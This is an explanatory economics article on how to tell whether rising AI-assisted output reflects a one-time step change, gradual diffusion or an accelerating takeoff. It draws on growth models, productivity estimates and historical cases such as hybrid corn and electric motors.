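# Fast Takeoff, Step Change or Gradual Diffusion: How to Tell Which Kind of Growth AI Is Producing

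## Three paths that rising output can follow

AI-assisted output is work that people produce wholly or partly with AI, such as code, scientific papers, proofs, goods or services. Several fields now produce much more of it than they did a few years ago, and economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about what kind of growth this is. Some expect a step change, in which output rises quickly to a higher level and then grows at its old rate again. Others compare AI with electricity and expect gradual diffusion, in which output rises over years or decades as the technology spreads and users slowly reorganise around it. In a fast takeoff, growth would keep accelerating within months or a few years, because AI output would help people develop better AI faster.

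Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Any of the three accounts can explain this doubling. Perhaps every author who has a use for AI already works with it and writes twice as many papers as before, in which case the rise is over. Perhaps only a quarter of authors use it and they write five times as many, which also doubles the total but leaves three quarters of authors who have yet to start. Or the tools may be getting better because AI helps to build them, and then the next doubling could take less than two years. Predicting future submissions requires knowing who uses AI, how much more they produce with it, and whether that gain is growing.

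### Levels and growth rates

Output can be measured as a count, which treats every paper, line of code or finished task as equal, or as a value, which weights each by its worth, usually the price buyers pay. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value, at market prices, of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counts can grow much faster than values if the additional papers or programs are worth less than the old ones. Preprints have no price, so doubling their number implies very little about GDP.

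Productivity is either output per hour worked or, as total factor productivity, output per unit of all inputs combined. A firm that doubles its sales by doubling its staff, machines and offices has grown without becoming more productive. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that long-run growth depends mainly on getting more value from the same or fewer inputs, which is why so much of the debate about AI and growth is about productivity.

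A gain in output or productivity can be a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a lasting rise in how much people produce, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. People regularly confuse the two when arguing about tax policy. Politicians promise permanently faster growth from reforms that are more likely to raise output once, as Page objected in *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*. Both effects are expressed as small percentages, which hides how different they are. The Tax Policy Center's *Comparing Estimates of the Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Policy* gives an example that compares a level effect of 0.3% with a growth effect of 0.4 percentage points a year. If GDP would otherwise stay at 100, the level effect leaves it at 100.3 at the end of the decade. The growth effect raises it to 100.4 after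 one year, about 100.8 after two, and about 104.1 after ten, a gain more than ten times as large.

A level effect looks like a growth effect while it is still under way. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Someone who measured growth during that period would have found a higher rate, but could not have told from the rate alone that the increase was temporary.

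Growth rates are also easy to misjudge because they compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to first ask how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, more than double the current rate of about 2%. A rate of 16.6% would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year, which would multiply GDP by between four and eight over 15 years.

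### Adoption share and gain per adopter

A single piece of accounting covers all three accounts:

output relative to the old level = 1 + adoption share × gain per adopter

The adoption share is the fraction of possible users, firms or tasks that use the technology. The gain per adopter is the proportional increase in an adopter's useful output, adjusted for quality, so a gain of 0.5 means 50% more and a gain of 1 means twice as much. Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a day, and 40 of them adopt a tool that lets them make 50% more. The adopters now make 60 units a day and the others still make 60. Total output rises from 100 to 120, which matches the formula: 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

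The sum is exact only if adopters and non-adopters were equally productive to begin with and adoption doesn't change the non-adopters' output. If the two groups weren't equally productive, the share has to be weighted by what each used to produce. Submissions to arXiv were already growing long before AI could write a paragraph, so the "old level" should be what authors would have submitted without AI, which nobody observes.

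This identity shows where growth can come from, but it explains nothing by itself because it holds whatever happens. The adoption share cannot exceed 1, so once everyone who can use the technology does, output can rise further only if the gain per adopter rises.

In a step change, the share quickly reaches 100% and the gain stays fixed. If the gain is 3, output rises from 1 to 4 and stops there. In gradual diffusion, the share rises slowly, and the gain grows as users reorganise their work. The effect on output is the share multiplied by the gain, so it can be tiny at first. If a tenth of firms use a technology and gain 20% from it, output is only 2% higher. If nine tenths of firms use it twenty years later and have learned to get twice as much done, output is 90% higher, although growth may not have looked remarkable in any single year.

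In a takeoff, output rises because the gain from using AI keeps growing. AI-assisted research produces better AI, which lets the next round of research achieve more, and the gain grows faster with each round. The adoption share may have been 100% from the start, since a laboratory that builds AI has strong reasons to use it.

### Curves that start alike

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes down the basic curves as rules that link the speed at which a quantity A rises (dA/dt, its increase per unit of time) to the size that A has already reached. The simplest is

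dA/dt = kA

where k is a constant. Doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same time, and the result is exponential growth. A logistic curve has a second term that works as a brake:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the brake is too weak to notice and the curve is almost exponential. As A approaches K the two terms cancel and growth stops. This S-shape is the usual picture of a technology spreading through a population. For an accelerating path the rule is

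dA/dt = kAʳ, with r greater than 1

so that doubling A more than doubles the speed and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The table below gives one example of each. All the series start at 1 and double in about the first year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100. On the accelerating path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (one year, then 0.9 of a year, then 0.81). The final column shows a step change that doubles twice and stops at 4.

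| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Accelerating | Step that stops at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 28.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 95.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 415 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 2,754 | 4 |

At the end of year 2 the highest and lowest figures are about 12% apart, which is less than the error in most counts of AI-assisted work. In year 3 the step path separates from the other three, which are still within 40% of one another. By year 5 the accelerating path is nearly four times as high as the logistic curve, and by year 7 it is almost fifty times as high. The logistic curve doesn't look as if it is about to level off, because the amount it adds each year is still increasing in year 7, even though its percentage growth has been falling since the beginning.

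The accelerating path would reach infinity at year 10, because its infinitely many doubling times, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, add up to 10 years. This takes surprisingly little feedback. In the equation above, r is only about 1.15, which means each doubling of output multiplies the speed at which output rises by 2.2, compared with 2 on the exponential path.

The rule of 10% comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which applied it to the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Lifland gave the accelerating path a 45% chance, a plain exponential 45%, and doublings that take longer each time 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%, in the same order. Their evidence for acceleration was thin. Task length had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over 2019 to 2025, but there were few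 data points. They also had a hunch that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They published a new forecasting model in December 2025.

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, use the term "Type II growth explosion" for a model in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In their worked case, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes one period, output becomes infinite after two. They regard this as physically impossible, along with exponential growth that never ends. But growth could follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or some other input runs short.

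World population followed a hyperbolic curve for a while. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates and found that growth was accelerating. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that their formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the formula reached infinity on that date, give or take five and a half years. The formula matched the real figures for about thirty years, until the 1990s, and then failed completely.

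Growth can also keep accelerating without output becoming infinite at any date. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, Ord calculates that it would follow e raised to the power 0.05t², with t in months. That is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of growth, in which the growth rate rises without limit, a "Type I growth explosion". A rising growth rate is therefore evidence only of acceleration. Ord also argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

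### Mixed paths

The accounts have no sharp boundaries between them, partly because they depend on how closely one looks. Seen month by month, the step in the table is a very fast diffusion. With a gain of 3, a third of users have adopted by the end of year 1 and all by the end of year 2. Seen from a distance of fifty years, the spread of electric motors through factories would also look like a step.

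Repeated steps can look like steady growth. If a field gets a new tool every January, and each tool doubles output once and reaches everyone by December, year-end output will be 2, 4, 8 and then 16, the same figures as in the exponential column. Baily and colleagues explain the long productivity boost from the electric dynamo as a series of one-time gains that overlapped because each wave of adoption prompted further inventions. Growth of this kind lasts only as long as new steps keep arriving.

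A single process can also shift from one kind of growth to another. Ord thinks AI research could plausibly begin with exponential growth at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the growth rate climbs, and this stage is a takeoff. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential, because each round of building a better system takes some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can remove. Finally, it levels off like a logistic curve. Two observers measuring the process a few years apart could therefore correctly identify different kinds of growth.

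### AI research, single fields and the whole economy

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different things. The feedback that defines a takeoff is most direct in AI research, where better AI is both the output and an input. Even there, a great deal can change without a takeoff. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup then stayed at ten, there would be a level effect on the amount of research done each year but a growth effect on AI capabilities, because a decade of progress at the old pace would arrive every year. Ord uses this case to warn that the speed could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changes.

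AI research also lacks a natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether AI capabilities are "accelerating" can therefore depend on the scale, and anyone who claims they are should specify which one they used.

In a single field such as mathematics, most of the improvement comes from outside the field. A new theorem rarely makes the model that proved it better at proving the next, so the field's output depends on how many mathematicians use AI, how much they gain from it, and how often AI companies release stronger models. This suggests a step change or gradual diffusion, or a series of steps for as long as the releases continue. Programming is harder to classify because some of the code that AI writes, unlike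 the code for an airline's booking system, is used to build AI and is therefore part of the feedback loop.

The whole economy can follow yet another path. Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Higher predictions are common among people who work in AI, mainly, they think, because people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to everything else. But if an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubled its output overnight at unchanged prices, and nothing else changed, GDP would get a one-time increase of only 2%.

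## Step change: a gain that comes once

The standard theory of economic growth predicts a one-time increase from almost any single invention, however useful. The theory goes back to a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In a simple form, it makes output per worker depend on technology and equipment:

output per worker = A × (capital per worker)ᵅ

A stands for technology in the broadest sense, which statisticians try to measure as total factor productivity. Capital means machines, buildings and software. The exponent α is about one third, and because it is less than 1, capital has diminishing returns. A second computer, for example, helps an accountant much less than the first did. People save and invest a fixed fraction of output, and a fixed fraction of capital wears out every year. As capital accumulates, each addition yields less output and therefore less new saving,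 while wear grows in proportion to the capital. Eventually investment only replaces what wears out. From then on, output per worker can grow only if A grows.

### Why growth returns to its old rate

Suppose an invention raises A by 10%, once. Output per worker rises by 10% as soon as everyone uses the invention. People save part of the extra output and invest it in more capital, which raises output a little further. Each round adds less than the one before, and the process ends when the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level. If α is one third, output per worker ends up about 15% higher (1.1^1.5 ≈ 1.15). After that, it grows at the same rate as it would have without the invention.

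But inventions take time to spread. If a tenth of workplaces adopt it each year, A grows about one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years, until every workplace has adopted it. The extra growth then fades over several more years while capital catches up. The growth rate rises because the number of users is increasing, so a technology that everyone already uses adds nothing to growth, even if it is essential.

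Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, give figures for two earlier technologies that roughly fit this pattern. In Europe, output per hour grew by 1.8% a year in 1899–1913, by 3.1% in 1921–1932, when electricity was spreading, and by 1.4% in 1933–1938. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year in 1984–1995, by 2.2% in 1996–2007, as firms took up computers and the internet, and by 1.0% in 2008–2017. Both times, growth afterwards fell below its old rate, which Solow's model doesn't predict. The later periods also include much of the Great Depression and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, so saturation probably explains only part of the slowdown. Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade if it repeats the electricity boom, or 0.8 if it repeats the computer and internet boom. In either case, the addition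 will end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

### Hulten's rule and two ten-year estimates

Solow's model says nothing about how large the step will be. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives a quick way to estimate it:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of total cost × average saving on those tasks

If an economy spends $100 on making its goods, including $20 on tasks that AI can help with, and AI makes those tasks 25% cheaper, the same goods now cost $95. The $5 saved can pay for about 5% more output. How clever the technology is and how hard the tasks used to be affect this gain only through the tasks' share of spending and the percentage saved on them. The rule is an approximation because it holds spending patterns fixed, whereas people change what they buy when prices change. It also assumes that prices roughly reflect costs.

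Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the rule to AI. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, split the two numbers into four:

gain over ten years = GDP share of exposed tasks × fraction of them where AI is profitable × saving on labour × labour's share of the cost

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got ten times the gain. The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where visitors can compare the estimates and change them. The last column shows the result of Acemoglu's calculation when his inputs are replaced, one at a time, with Aghion and Bunel's.

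| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with only this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Fraction where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** | |

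The first input makes the most difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who went through the tasks in each job and counted those that AI could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities that jobs require. To use this share of tasks as a share of GDP, Aghion and Bunel make the extra assumption that the two are about the same, reasoning that exposed tasks are unlikely to cluster in a few industries.

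The second gap concerns how costs change over time. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the day, US firms would save money by using AI in only 23% of the tasks that involve computer vision. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure for ten years amounts to assuming that AI will never get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, as another study found for computing, the share of tasks where AI saves money reaches about 50% within a decade. If costs fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. This seems the stronger of their two main changes, although a figure for computer vision may be a poor guide to language models, with or without this adjustment.

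Both calculations average the labour savings found in experiments with people at work. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain for writers and a 14% gain for customer-service staff to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel added a 56% gain from a study of programmers, and for the customer-service staff they used the gain of about 25% reached after a few months.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the adoption share, and multiplying the other two gives the gain per adopter. Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6% of the economy and raise productivity there by about 14%. Aghion and Bunel expect 30% and 23%. The two estimates differ much more on how widely people will use AI than on how much it will help them.

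Aghion and Bunel combine the highest and lowest values they found in the literature and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a baseline of 0.68. These annual figures are a ten-year total divided by ten, not a lasting increase in the growth rate, and the formula implies no further growth in year eleven.

The same is true of newer estimates that the MIT Stone Center added to its comparison. In 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues worked out three scenarios for the six years to 2030, with total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the most extreme one, AI can affect half of all tasks, people use it in 60% of the cases where it could help, and productivity in those cases more than doubles. Hulten's approximation, which multiplies the inputs, gives 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4% for the same scenarios, so its error is negligible for small changes and about one percentage point for the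 largest.

### Tasks that are missing from the list

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people already do and pay for. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels before the calculation begins. One of these channels is better models. A list from 2023 reflects what people then expected AI to do, and each stronger model can add tasks to it.

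Acemoglu's list is short because he separates easy tasks from hard ones, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, depend on context, and it may take years to find out whether someone did them well. Acemoglu expects AI to offer little help with hard tasks. Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the 2026 scenarios, thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will gradually take on harder tasks. The commentary points out that AI systems have passed medical licensing and bar exams but struggle to fold laundry, which fits neither view neatly. It proposes wages as a test. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers keep theirs, Acemoglu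 is probably right.

It also reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's estimate, which it gives as 0.71%, and Korinek's highest scenario, 18%. But Acemoglu's figure is a total over ten years, and Korinek's is an annual growth rate. Ten years of growth at 18% would make the economy more than five times as large.

The list of tasks matters so much because each addition to it can bring another one-time gain. Suppose better models added tasks worth a further 4.6% of the economy every year, with the same 14% gain each time. Acemoglu's ten-year gain would then arrive every year, adding about 0.66 percentage points to annual growth, and this could continue for about 22 years until the list included every task. Hulten's rule allows for this because it gives only the size of each gain, so the number of gains has to be estimated separately.

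Calculations based on existing costs leave out tasks that nobody does because they would take too long, since those tasks make up none of the total cost. An AI system at Notre Dame in Paris has transcribed 14,600 pages of the cathedral's medieval records. Julie Claustre, the historian who leads the project, estimates that the same work would take several decades by hand. No budget in 2023 included that labour, so a calculation based on existing costs could not have counted the saving.

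### Clearing a backlog

Clearing a backlog can also produce a sudden jump in output, for reasons that have little to do with Solow's or Hulten's work. Many fields have old problems that people have identified but never had time to solve. A new tool can clear most of them quickly, and after that the amount of work depends on how many new problems arrive.

Historical ciphers are an unusually clear example. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, maintains an online list of unsolved coded letters. Before AI, people worked through it slowly and often needed luck. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a February post on Tomokiyo's blog, describes a coded paragraph that a French ambassador sent to King Henry III in 1574. The paragraph may have been too short to break by analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding a 1578 letter with the plain text written in the margin.

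Tomokiyo told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list between mid-September and mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). One of these people, a 27-year-old AI engineer named Carter Church, worked on an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had sat unread in an online archive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the code in six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. AFP reported that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools.

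A few weeks of work is not much for a puzzle that had lasted more than 200 years. The letter had stayed unread mainly because nobody thought it worth the time. Historians, Church said, "have more important problems to solve". So the jump came partly because AI could do something difficult, and partly because it took so little time that people could use it on problems they had been ignoring.

The list also suited AI well. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, says current models do best when experts have already identified the problems, the data are fully digitised, the work calls for languages, mathematics, custom code or searches through large datasets, and anyone can tell whether a proposed solution is right. Unsolved ciphers in an online archive meet all these conditions. Much of the rest of history does not, and neither do the ciphers that are left. Tomokiyo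 expects some to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to work with. The Danzay paragraph was probably a problem of this type, and solving it took a new document.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how monthly output changes when people clear a backlog. Four new problems join the list each month. Before AI, people solve one a month, so the list has slowly grown to 100. Then an AI tool lets them solve half the list each month, including that month's new problems.

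| Month | New problems | Solved | Left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month before AI | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Long run | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Output rises 52-fold in the first month, and anyone who extended that trend would expect extraordinary growth. In the second month output falls by almost half, although the tool works as well as before. In the long run people solve four problems a month because only four arrive. That is still a step up, to four times the old rate, but it is much smaller than the initial burst. If people had been solving all four new problems each month before AI, monthly output would return to its old level, and the only lasting gain would be the old problems they had cleared.

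A better tool makes the burst higher and shorter. If people could use it to solve 90% of the list each month, they would solve 94 problems in month 1, 13 in month 2 and about five in month 3, and output would still settle at four a month. The long-run rate rises only if problems arrive faster. AI may help with this by making more texts readable, which is likely to raise new questions. Researchers are using it to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts and to read the Herculaneum scrolls, which the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in 79 AD. A stronger model could also make some of the remaining hard problems easy, which would set off another, probably smaller, burst.

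To identify a backlog effect in other fields, including mathematics with its lists of open problems, it would therefore help to count how many solvable problems are left and how many new ones appear each month. The number of solutions, which usually makes the news, isn't enough on its own to tell a lasting increase from a backlog that is about to run out.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Whether AI's effect on the wider economy will be a single step depends partly on what kind of invention it is. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds, each named after an example. The light bulb stands for inventions that produce a one-time gain, as in Solow's model. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, stands for general-purpose technologies. The microscope stands for "inventions of methods of invention", tools that make research cheaper. They expect the second and third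 kinds to raise growth for longer. They acknowledge that even the light bulb was not a pure case, because demand for electric light led to central power stations.

They apply three tests for a dynamo. It must spread widely, it must prompt further inventions among its users, and the core technology must keep improving. They judged that by mid-2025 generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) met the last test most clearly, counting only improvements that don't come from spending more. The cost of training a model of a given size had halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of computing on comparable graphics chips had fallen by 24% a year for 17 years. They also thought the case for further inventions was fairly strong, with examples such as robots that take instructions from language models and new ways of designing products. The case for wide adoption was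 weakest, since few firms outside the large corporations used the technology.

To decide whether a technology is a microscope, they look at whether it improves observation, analysis, communication or the organisation of research, and they find that generative AI offers examples of all four. It can fill in the missing parts of telescope images, measure opinions in large collections of text and draft grant applications. Simulations could replace some animal tests, so laboratories would need fewer facilities. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

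Their indicators for the microscope show that researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover with it. Scientists were 0.9% of US workers but made 6.4% of the requests to Anthropic's model Claude. Only 0.9% of all requests were for scientific discovery tasks, so scientists were mostly asking for help with other things. About 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when presenting results to investors, which shows interest at most. Patents that mention AI had risen by half, but many of those are presumably for inventions in AI, and are weak evidence of its use as a research tool. Early versions of their paper also cited a study that seemed to show a large acceleration in materials science. They dropped it after the author's university and other researchers questioned whether it was genuine, and they noted that credible evidence on research efficiency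 was still needed.

But even if the classification is right, we can't tell from it how large the gain will be or how soon it will come. Baily and colleagues' list of general-purpose technologies includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship and the computer, whose gains came at very different speeds. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came about fifty years later. The same total gain can look like a boom or like almost nothing, depending on how long it takes to arrive. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expect generative AI to eventually raise US labour productivity by 15%. That would add 1.4 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, but less than 0.3 if spread over fifty, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

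Current growth already includes the effects of earlier technologies, among them the machine learning that companies such as Amazon and Facebook adopted in the 2010s. If those effects are fading, generative AI has to make up for the loss before growth can rise. For this reason, Baily and colleagues predict only that productivity will be higher than it would have been without AI, and leave a wide range for both the size and the timing of the gain.

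Even AI's effect on research may be a one-time gain. Aghion and Bunel left this effect out of their 6.8% estimate, and think it could raise the growth rate permanently, though they can't say by how much. A tool that doubles what each researcher finds in a year would double the flow of new ideas at first. But if ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out, the flow will shrink again unless the tool keeps improving or the number of researchers keeps growing.

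## Gradual diffusion: how a technology spreads and firms reorganise around it

Gradual diffusion combines two processes. People start using the technology, which raises the adoption share, and they have to change how they work to get much out of it, which raises the gain per adopter. Reorganising usually takes longer, so a technology can be in most workplaces for years and still add little to output.

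### The spread of use

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve. If P is the adoption share and t is time, the curve is

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is again the ceiling, b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share rises fastest halfway to the ceiling, when there are many users to copy and still many people left to persuade. If t is in years, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 years when b is 1 and 8.8 years when b is 0.5.

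The formula can't explain how the process begins. New users come only from copying existing ones, so if nobody uses the technology, nobody ever starts. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a model that solves this problem by adding influence from outside:

fraction of eventual users who join in a year = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction who have already adopted. The constant p measures outside influence, such as advertising and news reports, and q measures imitation of existing users. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve again. The table shows an invented case in which 10,000 firms will eventually adopt a tool, p is 0.02 and q is 0.5.

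| Year | Firms that join through outside influence | Firms that join by imitation | Users at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 196 | 98 | 494 |
| 4 | 182 | 417 | 1,518 |
| 6 | 153 | 894 | 3,378 |
| 8 | 107 | 1,243 | 5,980 |
| 10 | 55 | 994 | 8,311 |
| 12 | 19 | 431 | 9,497 |

Firms have no one to imitate in year 1, but in year 8, when the most firms join, imitators outnumber other new users by almost twelve to one. Without imitation, only about 2,150 firms would be using the tool after twelve years. A burst of publicity therefore produces early users but is a poor guide to how far the technology will spread, which depends on whether those users give others a reason to copy them.

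### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while in Georgia adoption didn't get going until about 1948. To explain such differences, Griliches summarised the yearly figures for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts with three numbers. The origin is the date when hybrids reached 10% of their eventual share, the slope is b in the equation above, and the ceiling, K, is the eventual share itself. The table gives his results for five states and the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling that each slope implies.

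| State | Origin | Slope | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

The curves fit very well, but Griliches advised readers to take the measures of fit "with a grain of salt". He had chosen each ceiling by trying different values until the plotted points formed a straight line, and he had left out the years below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling. This was reasonable for a process that was largely over. In 1938 nobody could have chosen the ceilings that way, which is one reason the curve is more useful for summarising the past than for forecasting.

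Regions began adopting hybrid corn at different times mainly because of supply, as Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to develop suitable plants for each region separately. Seed companies went first to the regions where farmers grew the most corn per square mile, since selling there was cheapest. Good hybrids were available in the Midwestern Corn Belt in the early 1930s but reached the South only in the mid-1940s, so Southern farmers seemed slow to adopt because they had no good hybrids to buy for about ten years.

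The slopes depended on how profitable it was to switch. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn everywhere, but a 15% gain added 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yielded 50 and only 3 on land that yielded 20. Farmers on good land therefore earned more by switching and could see the difference sooner. Almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers using hybrids was higher than the share of corn land planted with them.

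Profit also explained the ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn land, because the seed paid for itself only on the better or irrigated fields. Griliches thought that better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise a ceiling.

AI could spread unevenly for the same reasons. A profession for which nobody has built a good AI product is like Georgia in 1940, and low use in that profession is weak evidence of whether people would want one. A ceiling on adoption measured with this year's models may also rise with next year's models.

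### Lags between countries

Hybrid corn spread quickly by historical standards. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use tends to grow steeply at first and then flatten, so a curve that is still flattening quickly suggests a recent start.

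Lags vary widely around the average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag between its invention and its arrival was roughly four years shorter. Part of this acceleration may come from the data, which end in 2003, too early to show a 50-year lag for a technology invented in the 1980s. But *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later study of 31 technologies in 139 countries published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, also found that lags had declined. It puts the average lag at 41 years.

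Technologies can reach poor countries sooner without being used as heavily there as in rich ones. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the delay between a technology's arrival in rich and poor countries had shrunk over the past two centuries, while the gap in how much they used it had widened. The logistic curve often fits the share of people who use a technology, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that it no longer fits once the amount of use is included. For example, the number of people with a telephone stops rising when everyone has one, but each of them can go on making more calls.

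### Electric motors in factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer*, an article that has shaped most later discussion of slow reorganisation. Economists could not explain why computers had spread through offices with so little visible effect on productivity. David replied that electricity had a similar history. Edison had a working light bulb in 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. But as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, only 3% of US homes had electric light at the turn of the century, and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors supplied about half by 1920, and the big productivity gains in manufacturing came in the following decade. The microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, so by David's comparison the computer was about as far along as electricity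 had been in 1900.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that ran to every machine. Because of this, according to History News Network, owners built the factory on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and building.

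This swap saved energy, as Baily and colleagues point out, but energy was a small part of a factory's costs. If power was 3% of costs and the motor cut that by a third, Hulten's rule gives a total saving of only 1%.

Factories gained much more when they gave each machine its own small motor. Without shafts, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor and in a lighter building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This saved labour, space and materials as well as power. But owners had to redesign the whole factory, find out by experiment which layouts worked, and then hire and train people differently, since workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Owners who already had a sound building had little reason to abandon it.

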